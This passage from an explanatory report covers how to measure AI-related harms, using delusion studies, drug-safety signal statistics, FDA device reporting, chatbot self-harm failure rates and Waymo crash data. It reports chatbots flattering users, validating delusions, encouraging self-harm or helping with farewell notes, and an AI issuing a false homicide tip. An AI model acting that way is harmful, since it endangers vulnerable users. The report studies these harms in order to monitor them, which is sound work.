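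Every log in the study came from someone who reported harm, and the researchers excluded those without signs of delusion. The percentages therefore describe these 19 people, not chatbot users in general. Chatbots may flatter contented users just as much, but the study included none for comparison. Because the logs were donated, the sample also favours people who kept their logs and were willing to share embarrassing conversations.

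Surveys can reach people who would never share their logs. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 accounts that the Human Line Project collected through an online form between August 2025 and February 2026. People who said they had been harmed wrote 95 of them, and relatives, friends and partners wrote the other 90. Clinicians judged that 102 of the accounts described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the beliefs in 50 of those. A third of all the accounts mentioned a relationship breaking down. Four accounts, all from people close to the user, described a death by suicide.

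Loss of insight, meaning that someone no longer recognises that they are ill, was 37.9 percentage points more common in accounts by other people than in first-person accounts. This is expected, because a person in the middle of a delusion rarely reports having one. The form for relatives also asked directly whether the person had described the AI as conscious, which may partly explain why belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme among the delusions.

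Morrin and colleagues present their results as an early warning, not an estimate of how common the problem is. They could not verify the accounts, and the clinicians agreed only moderately on which ones described delusions. The Human Line Project also supplied some of Moore and colleagues' logs, so the two studies may include some of the same people and should not count as fully independent evidence.

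Surveys of representative samples avoid self-selection, but so far they have mostly asked about use. Mengesha and colleagues cite one from October 2025 in which 35% of Americans aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. The survey counts people, whereas Anthropic's 2.9% is a share of conversations, which can explain the gap. Someone who has one conversation with Claude for emotional support each week and 50 about code would be a weekly user in the survey, but only one of those 51 conversations would count towards Anthropic's percentage. A survey could also ask about harm, but it would miss people who had died or were too ill to answer, and those who did not connect their problems with a chatbot.

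### Harm that leaves no matching record

A developer's log ends when the user stops typing, so it doesn't record what happens to them afterwards. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that it is safe to combine two medicines, and that person thanks it, takes both and collapses the next day. The log accurately records a satisfied user, and the hospital's notes accurately record a drug interaction but probably don't mention AI, so neither reveals the incident on its own.

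Linking usage records to health records would require the patient's consent or a legal power to match records, which few countries would readily grant. A hospital could ask patients with certain conditions whether they had consulted a chatbot and, if so, whether researchers could see the conversation. Researchers would need to follow both chatbot users and other people over time to find out whether the users fare worse.

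If someone develops a delusion while talking to an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no log of the conversation, so neither Clio nor OpenAI's classifiers could detect the delusion. Doctors and surveys still could if they asked about AI in general, because they get their information from the person rather than the company's records. The Danish search would have found a patient who used such a model only if the notes contained the word "chatbot" or called the model ChatGPT. The conversation might survive on the patient's computer, but researchers could read it only if the patient shared it.

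## Picking out signals from many reports

Where nobody can search logs or medical notes, investigators depend on the reports that people send in. One report seldom proves much, but an agency with thousands can check whether a particular harm is reported unusually often with a product. Drug safety agencies, which have the most practice at this, call these submissions spontaneous reports and receive too many to compare by hand. The FDA was handling about 6 million reports a year, on products from vaccines to animal food, when it began merging its seven databases in 2026.

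### Comparing one product with the rest

Spontaneous reports, like news archives, do not show how many people used a product. Analysts therefore check whether a harm makes up a larger share of the reports on one drug than of the reports on all other drugs in the database. This is called disproportionality analysis, and it could work the same way for AI.

Suppose a database holds 10,000 reports on chatbots, of which 1,000 are about chatbot A.

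| | Mention harm X | Do not mention X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| All other chatbots | 60 | 8,940 | 9,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is X's share of the reports on A divided by its share of the reports on the others. X appears in 4% of A's reports and 0.67% of the rest, so the ratio is 6.0. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares. The odds are 40 to 960 for A and 60 to 8,940 for the others, which gives about 6.2. If a and b are the first two numbers in A's row, and c and d are the ones below them, the formulas are:

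PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

ROR = (a × d) ÷ (b × c)

Analysts usually want more than a high ratio before they call something a signal. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* applies a common rule that requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. Chatbot A easily meets these criteria, with an interval from 4.0 to 8.9 and a chi-squared of about 101.

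The PRR depends on everything else people report about A, so a PRR of 6.0 does not mean that A's users are six times as likely to suffer X. Suppose 500 of A's other reports were about a billing fault. If the developer had fixed that fault before anyone complained, X would make up 8% of A's reports and the PRR would be 12, even though X had harmed the same number of people.

The choice of comparison group also affects which signals appear. *Adverse event signals associated with targeted therapy plus chemotherapy in colorectal cancer* compared the drugs it studied only with other drugs in reports on colorectal cancer, because cancer patients differ from other patients in ways that have nothing to do with the drug. Someone studying a companion chatbot might likewise compare it with other companion chatbots, whose users may be lonelier than people who use a coding assistant. But if every companion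 chatbot caused the same harm equally often, each would have a PRR of about 1 and the comparison would show no signal.

### Why Bayesian versions shrink small numbers

Ratios based on very few reports are unreliable. To see why, analysts can calculate how many reports of a pairing they would expect if the product and the harm were unrelated. This is the product's total times the harm's total, divided by all reports. For chatbot A and harm X, that is 1,000 × 100 ÷ 10,000, or 10 reports. The database has 40, four times as many. (This ratio is lower than the PRR because the comparison now includes A's own reports.) If an obscure chatbot has five reports and one mentions X, the expected number is 0.05, so that single report is 20 times the expected number. A database with thousands of products and harms will contain many such pairings by chance.

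Bayesian methods start from the assumption that a pairing is unremarkable and move away from it only as reports accumulate. The version used by the World Health Organization's (WHO) monitoring centre in Uppsala adds half a report to both numbers:

shrunken ratio = (observed + ½) ÷ (expected + ½)

The obscure chatbot's ratio falls from 20 to 2.7, while chatbot A's falls only from 4.0 to 3.9. The centre's information component is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio. *An Updated 16-Year Pharmacovigilance Analysis of Neuropsychiatric Safety Profiles* counts the component as a signal if the lower end of its 95% interval is above zero. The lower end is about 1.4 for chatbot A and −2.3 for the obscure one.

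Another Bayesian method, the Multi-item Gamma Poisson Shrinker, uses the whole database to determine how strongly to shrink its estimates. Some researchers combine methods. *Androgenetic alopecia drugs and male infertility* accepted a signal only if it passed the PRR, the ROR and both Bayesian tests. Requiring all four should reduce false alarms, but it also makes it easier to miss a real harm that has few reports so far.

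### Missing, repeated and prompted reports

Most side effects are never reported to a drug agency. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries that found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. Severe reactions can go unreported too. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Only 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme.

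If 94% of cases go unreported, an agency would need about 50 cases to receive the three reports that the usual rule requires. Under-reporting delays signals, but it does not always distort them. If A's users report every harm half as often as other people do, a and b both halve and the odds ratio stays the same. If everybody reports X more readily than other harms, a and c grow by the same factor and the ratio again stays the same. The ratio is distorted when people become more willing to report one specific harm from one specific product.

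Publicity can raise a PRR even when nobody else has been hurt. Suppose a news story links chatbot A to harm X, and 60 people who had already suffered X while using A decide to report it. A now has 100 reports of X out of 1,060, and its PRR rises from 6.0 to about 14.

New Zealand's national monitoring centre had received 14 reports about a thyroid drug in about 30 years. In 2007, the manufacturer changed the tablets' inactive ingredients but kept the active ingredient the same. In the 18 months after the change, amid heavy media coverage, the centre received more than 1,400 reports, as Kate Faasse and colleagues described in the *BMJ* in 2009.

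An analyst can check whether news coverage inflated the ratio by calculating it separately for reports that arrived before the coverage. For chatbot A, the ratio for the earlier reports would still be 6.0, so the coverage inflated a signal that already existed. If the earlier reports had shown nothing unusual, the signal would be more doubtful. But the analyst should not discard the later reports, because all 60 of those people were harmed.

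Duplicate reports also inflate the ratio. FDA's *MDR Data Files* explains that the agency's device database keeps a separate record for each source, so an event reported by a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a volunteer produces four records. If ten of A's 40 reports of X were duplicates, removing them would lower its PRR to about 4.5. Duplicates matter most when there are few reports, since a single event reported three times could meet the three-report minimum.

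A single record can also cover many cases. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the 12 entries they found for 2025 on chatbots and self-harm covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances, mostly because a few entries summarised a widespread problem. The FDA's device database has a field for the number of events a report summarises.

Many reports on one product can hide a signal for another, which is known as masking. Suppose a lawsuit against chatbot B prompts 1,000 extra reports of harm X. X's share of reports on chatbots other than A rises from 0.67% to 10.6%, and A's PRR falls from 6.0 to 0.4. A now looks safer than average, although nothing about it has changed. Analysts can find masked signals by removing the dominant product and recalculating, but only if they suspect which product is responsible.

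### How often the signals are right

In 2000, Marie Lindquist and colleagues published a test of the Uppsala centre's Bayesian method. They ran it on the WHO's database as it stood in early 1993, then checked reference books from 2000 to see which pairings of drug and reaction had become recognised side effects. The method had flagged 107 new pairings involving new drugs, and the researchers reported that 44% of its signals proved right. Of the others, 17 could be neither confirmed nor ruled out, so they can't be counted as false alarms.

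The paper also compared the method with the centre's older procedure, in which experts reviewed the reports. The experts had raised ten signals from the same period, and the method found six of them. Four of those six later appeared in the reference books, and none of the four it missed did. The method therefore found every confirmed signal in this group, but four signals are too few for a reliable estimate of its sensitivity.

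Many signals also point to harms that are already known. In 2001, Stephen Evans and colleagues applied the PRR to British reports on 15 newly marketed drugs and got 481 signals. About 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably due to the patients' illnesses, and the remaining 17% needed further investigation. Detecting known side effects is evidence that the method works, but staff still have to sort through them to find the new ones.

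Later research confirmed a signal from reports about the cholesterol drug cerivastatin. Bayer withdrew the drug in August 2001, after the FDA had received reports of 31 deaths in the United States from rhabdomyolysis, a severe muscle breakdown. Other statins can cause this too, but deaths were reported far more often with cerivastatin. In 2004, David Graham and colleagues examined the records of more than 250,000 patients and reported 5.34 hospitalized cases for every 10,000 years of treatment with cerivastatin alone, compared with 0.44 for three other statins.

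The FDA received many reports of suicidal behaviour and depression in people taking varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, and in 2009 it required the drug to carry its most prominent type of warning. In 2011, Thomas Moore and colleagues calculated an odds ratio of 8.4 for such reports compared with nicotine replacement products. But a trial of 8,144 smokers, published in 2016, found no significant increase in serious psychiatric events with varenicline compared with nicotine patches or a placebo. The FDA removed the warning that December.

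Mood changes from giving up smoking don't easily explain the figure of 8.4, because people on nicotine replacement were trying to quit too. Publicity is a more likely cause, because varenicline had been in the news since 2007. Reports linking chatbots to suicide could be misleading for similar reasons. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell, and the best-known chatbot will probably attract the most reports. However, the cerivastatin case is a reason not to dismiss such reports before anyone has done a better study.

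### AI in the FDA's device reports

The FDA's database of medical device reports, MAUDE, already includes AI products and receives over 2 million reports a year. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions that would probably cause them if they happened again.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studied 823 AI-enabled devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A blood glucose meter with a phone app and a laboratory system that identifies microbes accounted for 594 of them. The paper states that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but in its breakdown the four largest product categories account for only 82%. On either figure, most devices had too few reports for any of the ratios above to be useful.

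The number of reports was also a poor guide to danger. Many of the reports on the glucose meter described user mistakes, such as using expired test strips, and Babic and colleagues suggest that its manufacturer may simply have been diligent about reporting. A platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

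Important details were often missing. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% did not state whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Some reports were in the wrong category. Both reports classified as deaths involved glucose meter users whose deaths, according to the reports, had no known connection with the device. In another case, the company reported an injury after a heart scan wrongly came back clear, but it investigated and attributed the error to a human analyst, not the software.

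Better forms would not catch every AI failure, because some are invisible in a single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be working properly. If it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, the estimate is far too high, but no individual patient's report would reveal this. The same is true of a device that gradually becomes less accurate as its patients change. Hospitals would have to find such faults by comparing many predictions with the outcomes, which is a form of active surveillance.

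*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether problems reported after release were associated with recalls. Of 903 AI devices, 52 had reports in MAUDE, 43 had been recalled, and only 14 were in both groups. Treating any MAUDE report as an alarm would therefore have flagged about a third of the recalled devices, and 38 of the 52 alarms would have been for devices that were not recalled. This comparison is rough because a report can follow a recall, and because the study matched devices by name, which may have missed some reports.

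The FDA warns against using the medical device reports it collects to calculate rates, track them over time or compare devices. Its *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* cites under-reporting, errors, unverified causes and missing information about how often people use each device.

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is meant to bring all its reports together and publish them as they arrive. In *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis expects AEMS to offer charts and device reports going back to 1986, whereas MAUDE covers only ten years. Companies' reporting duties have not changed. The firm also warns that easier access will lead to more misreadings of the data.

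The FDA planned to move device reports from MAUDE to AEMS by the end of May, but MAUDE seems to have remained in use after that, since *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) still used it in August. Neither the merger nor the faster publication adds the details that Babic and colleagues found missing.

Work by ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, may help more with AI. Its head said in November 2026 that it had an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI has also extended its own network for reporting device problems to cover AI. The FDA may soon depend more on evidence from real use. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before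 it authorises generative AI devices, in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

### What comparable AI data would need

Finding signals in AI reports would take a large enough database. If the invented database were a tenth of the size, with four reports of X among 100 on chatbot A and six among 900 on the others, the PRR would still be 6.0. But its confidence interval would run from 1.7 to 21, so the link could be weak or very strong. The AI Incident Database, with about 1,800 incidents of every kind, is closer in size to this smaller example than to the original.

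The reports would also need a shared list of terms for harms. If one person writes "psychosis", another "delusion" and a third "spiritual awakening", software that counts exact terms will find three rare harms instead of one common one. Medical regulators maintain such a list through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) and revise it every year. For the 2026 edition, IMDRF received 380 requests for changes and accepted 128 (IMDRF, 2026). It also matched its broader device-problem terms to MedDRA, the vocabulary used in drug reports. A separate IMDRF guide includes a worked example of AI software failing to read a chest X-ray correctly.

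Even this list is not detailed enough for AI. Ren and colleagues note that one broad category covers problems with both ordinary programs and AI systems, and IMDRF's release notes list no new device-problem terms for 2026. Many people who report device problems of all kinds cannot find a suitable term. In data from openFDA, the FDA's public data service, 15,295 reports between late April and late August 2026 used the code for "no appropriate term available", while 11,850 used "Computer Software Problem". A list for chatbots would need terms such as "reinforced a delusion" from the start, because adding a term later can make a harm look new when people had been reporting it under another name.

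Stable product names are harder to achieve. A drug keeps the same active ingredient for decades, but a developer can change a chatbot several times a month without changing its name. They may retrain the model, rewrite its hidden instructions or adjust its safety filters, and different users may have different versions on the same day. For example, OpenAI began releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025, found that it made ChatGPT too flattering, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. Someone harmed during those few days might report the harm weeks later and name only "ChatGPT", which doesn't identify the version they used.

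When a product is updated often, analysts can miss a signal whether they separate reports by version or combine them. Suppose chatbot A's 1,000 reports are spread evenly over 20 versions. If X is equally common in all of them, each version has only two reports of it, below the three-report minimum, even though the product as a whole has a PRR of 6.0. Now suppose only one version is faulty. Five of its 50 reports mention X, while the other 19 versions have about six reports of X among 950, the same rate as rival chatbots. The faulty version has a PRR of 15, but combining all the versions gives 11 reports of X in 1,000 and a PRR of 1.65, too low to count as a signal.

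Analysts would need to search by product and by version. A Bayesian method could help by shrinking each version's ratio towards the product's overall ratio instead of towards 1, so that the estimate for a version with few reports would also draw on reports about other versions. This only makes sense if the versions are similar, and a major update may have little in common with the version before it.

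None of this is possible unless the reports identify the AI system's version. MAUDE has fields for a device's brand, model and lot number, but no separate field for software version. Chatbot users usually don't know which version they used, so a form should ask for the time of the conversation and a link to it. The developer could then use its logs to look up the version, the hidden instructions and the filters. This would not work for a model running on someone's own computer, although the name of the downloaded file would often identify the version. The version is harder to identify for apps built on another company's model, because the app's developer may have to ask the model's developer which version was running, and the logs may be gone by then.

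## Turning counts into rates

If every report is genuine and nobody reports the same event twice, the number of reported incidents is the product of three numbers:

reported incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting propensity

Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a year, one conversation in 1,000 causes harm, and 1% of the people harmed report it. The database receives 100 reports. The next year, use triples, an update halves the risk, and news coverage doubles the share of victims who report. Reports triple to 300, although the number of people harmed rises only from 10,000 to 15,000 and each conversation is half as likely to cause harm.

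The probability that an incident gets reported is usually unknown. It cancels out when comparing two years if it stayed the same, but publicity often changes it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) therefore uses Google search interest to separate changes in risk from surges in attention. It also corrects for the delay between an event and its report. Adjusting for search interest can overcorrect, because a real increase in harm also makes people search more.

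### Asking a question that data can answer

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately, from whatever public sources exist. The analyst first writes a monitoring question with four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event to count, and the timeframe. One of their questions is about conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these a chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025.

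The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for each period from the best evidence available. The first choice is direct measurement by an authoritative source, followed by a combination of partial sources, and then by a range that experts consider plausible. If the experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst does not give an estimate. The analyst assigns the result the same confidence as the weaker of the harm and exposure estimates.

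Dividing the change in harm by the change in exposure gives the trend in harm per unit of exposure. The two trends together determine the label:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per unit of exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per unit of exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The question is unclassifiable if the analyst abstains or if either trend is too close to flat. The labels describe directions, not amounts, so a harm labeled "mitigating" can still hurt more people every year.

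### Chatbots and self-harm

No company publishes the number of conversations relevant to the self-harm question, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it from ChatGPT's figures. They divided ChatGPT's weekly users by its share of web traffic to chatbots, then kept the roughly 18% who are in the United States. This gave about 34 million weekly US chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, in line with OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning or intent.

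One estimate of harm multiplies the number of conversations by the share of undesired responses in OpenAI's tests of its successive default models. It uses a share of 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Failures to respond well | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
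| Failures per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

To test how well the data support the label "mitigating", Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation in which the true harm could plausibly be anywhere from half to double each estimate, and the true exposure from two-thirds to one and a half times. Failures per conversation fall in roughly 82% of random draws and rise in roughly 14%. The method treats only the difference, about 68%, as classifiable, so an even split would leave nothing classifiable. The final weights are 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating. These weights depend on the ranges chosen for harm and exposure, which are rough guesses.

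### Testing the assumptions

The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by a failure share, so any error in the number of users affects both and cancels out when one is divided by the other. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore comes entirely from OpenAI's test results. (The simulation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, which they are not.)

OpenAI chose examples for those tests that were likely to provoke bad responses, and warned that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the warning. The figures of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably far too high.

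A chatbot may fail far more often in tests than in real use, judging by one developer's data. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. On published test prompts about suicide and self-harm, Ash gave unsafe or overly direct answers up to 11.27% of the time. In 20,000 real conversations, they found three mentions of self-injury risk that did not trigger a crisis response, or 0.38% of the conversations their software had flagged. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the tests left out Ash's additional safety filters and defined failure differently.

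The trend could still be right if the tests overstated failures by the same factor in both years. They seem to have done so for the last step, from the August 2025 model to the October one. The failure share on OpenAI's automated test fell 61%, from 23% to 9%, and the company estimated a 65% drop in real traffic. The earlier step is less certain. Clinicians who compared the October model with GPT-4o, the default model until August, found 52% fewer undesired answers, whereas a fall from 60% to 8% is a drop of 87%. If the failure share had fallen by only 52% from August onwards, the average for 2025 would be about 42% instead of 33%.

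The boldest assumption is that one company's figures apply to every chatbot, since ChatGPT's share of use fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. Chatbots also differ in how well they respond to users in crisis. For *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 25 chatbots by posing as teenagers in crisis. Pediatricians rated 83% of replies from general assistants as appropriate, but only 22% of replies from companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner.

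If ChatGPT improved as estimated but all other chatbots, which had 40% of the conversations, kept failing in 60% of relevant conversations, the average failure share for 2025 would be about 44%. Even if the others had failed in every relevant conversation from August onwards, the average would be about 53%, so it would still have fallen. But the average could fall while teenagers who use companion chatbots remain in as much danger as before.

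Later tests suggest that other developers have improved too. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes more than 50,000 simulated conversations run by Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour. Leading models had become far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly, but most would still help an evidently distressed user with a farewell note. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how the analyst defines the risk event.

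Annual totals also don't show how harm changed during 2025. Total harm was higher than in 2024, but it fell after July. On the same assumptions, monthly failures peaked at more than 600,000 that month, then dropped in August and again in October as the failure share fell. In December they were below 150,000, less than a quarter of the peak and roughly the level of January 2024.

In the AI Incident Database, the matching entries rose sixfold, from two to 12, while estimated failures rose by a factor of 1.7. If both figures were right, a failure was about 3.6 times as likely to lead to an entry in 2025 as in 2024. Two entries are too few for a reliable ratio, but lawsuits and news coverage make such an increase believable.

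### Choosing what to divide by

The number of failures per conversation measures how safely a chatbot responds each time, which its developer needs to know. A parent might care more about the chance that a child will have at least one harmful conversation in a year. If children have twice as many conversations and each is half as likely to go wrong, the failure rate per conversation halves, but a child's chance of having a harmful conversation that year barely changes.

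Surveys usually count people. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Just over 60% of the sample used chatbots, so if the 14.7% refers to everyone surveyed, the share among users would be nearly a quarter. Neither figure can be compared with the 33%, which is a share of conversations about suicide or self-harm.

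Messages are a worse unit for this purpose because a long conversation that ends badly may contain hundreds of harmless messages, which would make the rate per message look low. OpenAI's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and the company has been working to keep them reliable.

### Driverless cars, where someone records the miles

Distance driven has been the standard measure of exposure in road safety for decades. Mengesha and colleagues also applied their method to automated vehicles in the United States, for which companies must report crashes. They counted 537 crash reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles over the same period, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles. Their simulation gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

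The distance is still an estimate, because only Waymo, the largest operator, publishes its driverless mileage. Mengesha and colleagues scaled up Waymo's miles using two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using just one estimate would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4 or 7.5, depending on which, both below the 2024 rate.

The amendment that relaxed the federal reporting order is a more serious problem. It took effect after 16 June 2025 (Waymo, 2025), so minor crashes became less likely to be reported halfway through the second year. To explain the whole fall in the rate, the amendment would have had to remove about 740 reports, which is a lot but possible. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and estimated that people would probably have reported only 22% of them to the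 police.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo uses more serious crashes to compare its cars with human drivers, and the amendment affects those crashes less. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
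| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

For serious injuries and deaths, this means about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

The benchmark comes from police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it toward the areas where its cars drive most. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a fleet compared with a single national average could appear to become safer just by moving to an area where crashes are less common.

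Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for air bags or serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage there.

Both rates must also use the same unit, either crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, Americans had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's records count each of its vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3. Comparing it with the 1.9 would make a fleet that drives as well as people look about 1.8 times as dangerous.

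The benchmark still does not adjust for time of day, and it includes drunk drivers and old cars. The age of the cars seems to explain little, because a study with the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models. Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but air bags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that deployed them fell by just as much. The cars also use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so the results are weak evidence of how they would perform elsewhere. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that a rate is better evidence than a raw count, but only as good as its benchmark and the match in driving conditions.

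The IIHS study reached a similar conclusion using a different method. IIHS removed duplicates and events that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. IIHS did the analysis independently, but Waymo supplied both the crash reports and the mileage data. IIHS could not calculate rates for any other company, and its president said the federal data system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

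*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars, which doesn't require mileage data. The comparison can show which types are unusually common among a company's crashes, but not how often its cars crash.

None of these rates measures blame. Waymo counts every crash its cars are in, whoever caused it. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes from the months up to June 2025 and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was a crash in which a wheel came off.

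### Why deaths need more miles

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough to make one statistically reliable. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the US death rate has been about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At a rate of 1.25, human drivers covering Waymo's distance would have caused about three deaths. With so few expected, a fleet could have none or twice as many by chance.

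If a fleet is half as dangerous as human drivers, it should have about eight events over a distance in which they would have 16. With eight events, the 95% confidence interval for the fleet's rate only just excludes the human rate. Human drivers would have 16 injury crashes in about 4 million miles, at Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 per million miles, but 16 deaths only in about 1.3 billion. Even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive about 300 million miles before the interval excluded the human death rate. These figures are rough because the national death rate includes freeways, but the comparison takes about 300 times as many miles for deaths as for injury crashes.

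Serious injuries are a reasonable substitute in the meantime, though a system could in principle prevent most injuries and still have a rare fatal fault. A new software version makes the problem harder because its record starts at zero miles. Waymo combines data from all its versions to have enough, so its average could hide a recent decline in safety.

### Attacks and fraud

Crash counts can be divided by miles driven, which accumulate whether or not a car crashes. Breaches are harder to turn into a rate because attackers don't record their attempts, and victims often never notice the ones that fail. If one bank blocks 99 of 100 attacks and another blocks nine of ten, each reports one breach, although the second bank's defences are ten times as likely to fail.

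Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms but abstained. Verizon's annual reports on data breaches recorded 117 breaches at such firms in one year and 50 in the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall at large firms probably reflects changes in which organisations contributed data, and the size of the firm was unknown in most cases. The reports also do not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not.

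Deepfake investment scams also could not be classified. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but the previous year's FBI report had no AI section, so there is no earlier figure to compare. Older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private consumer organisation.

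The useful denominator for scam complaints is the number of people whom scammers approached, which nobody knows. If AI lets criminals send ten times as many messages, losses could rise even as people become much better at spotting fakes. About 249 million American adults use the internet and could encounter a scam, but that number has hardly changed since 2023. A rate based on it would therefore rise about as fast as the complaints themselves.

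Mengesha and colleagues suggest that government authorities may hold enough confidential breach data to classify the attacks on financial firms. Those data would improve the count of successful attacks, but calculating a rate would also require firms to record the attacks they blocked.

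## Finding the causes of a single incident

A rate shows how often something goes wrong, but not why it went wrong on a particular day. To explain a single incident, an investigator has to work out which earlier conditions contributed to it.

### Tests of causation

The simplest approach is the but-for test, under which a factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The editors of the AI Incident Database already use this test. By this test, live web access was a cause of Anthropic's false homicide tip, because the tip could not have reached Philadelphia's police without it.

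The but-for test fails when either of two factors would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose two AI agents send commands to delete the same folder at the same instant. If either command had not been sent, the other would still have deleted the folder, so the test wrongly implies that neither command caused the loss.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a fix in 1985, building on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A factor counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the harm. The first agent's command, its permission to delete files and the lack of a backup were together enough to lose the folder. Without the command, the other two conditions would not have been enough, so the command was a cause. By the same reasoning, the second agent's command was also a cause.

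Timing also affects which commands count as causes. If the second command had arrived a minute late, the first would already have deleted the folder, and only the first would be a cause. A developer therefore cannot disprove its part in a harm by showing that another fault was about to produce the same result.

Both tests count far too many things as causes, including the electricity supply and the decision to create the folder. Investigators therefore have to choose which causes to report, and they usually pick the ones that were unusual or that somebody could change.

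### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. Its sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking down towards a phone, looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

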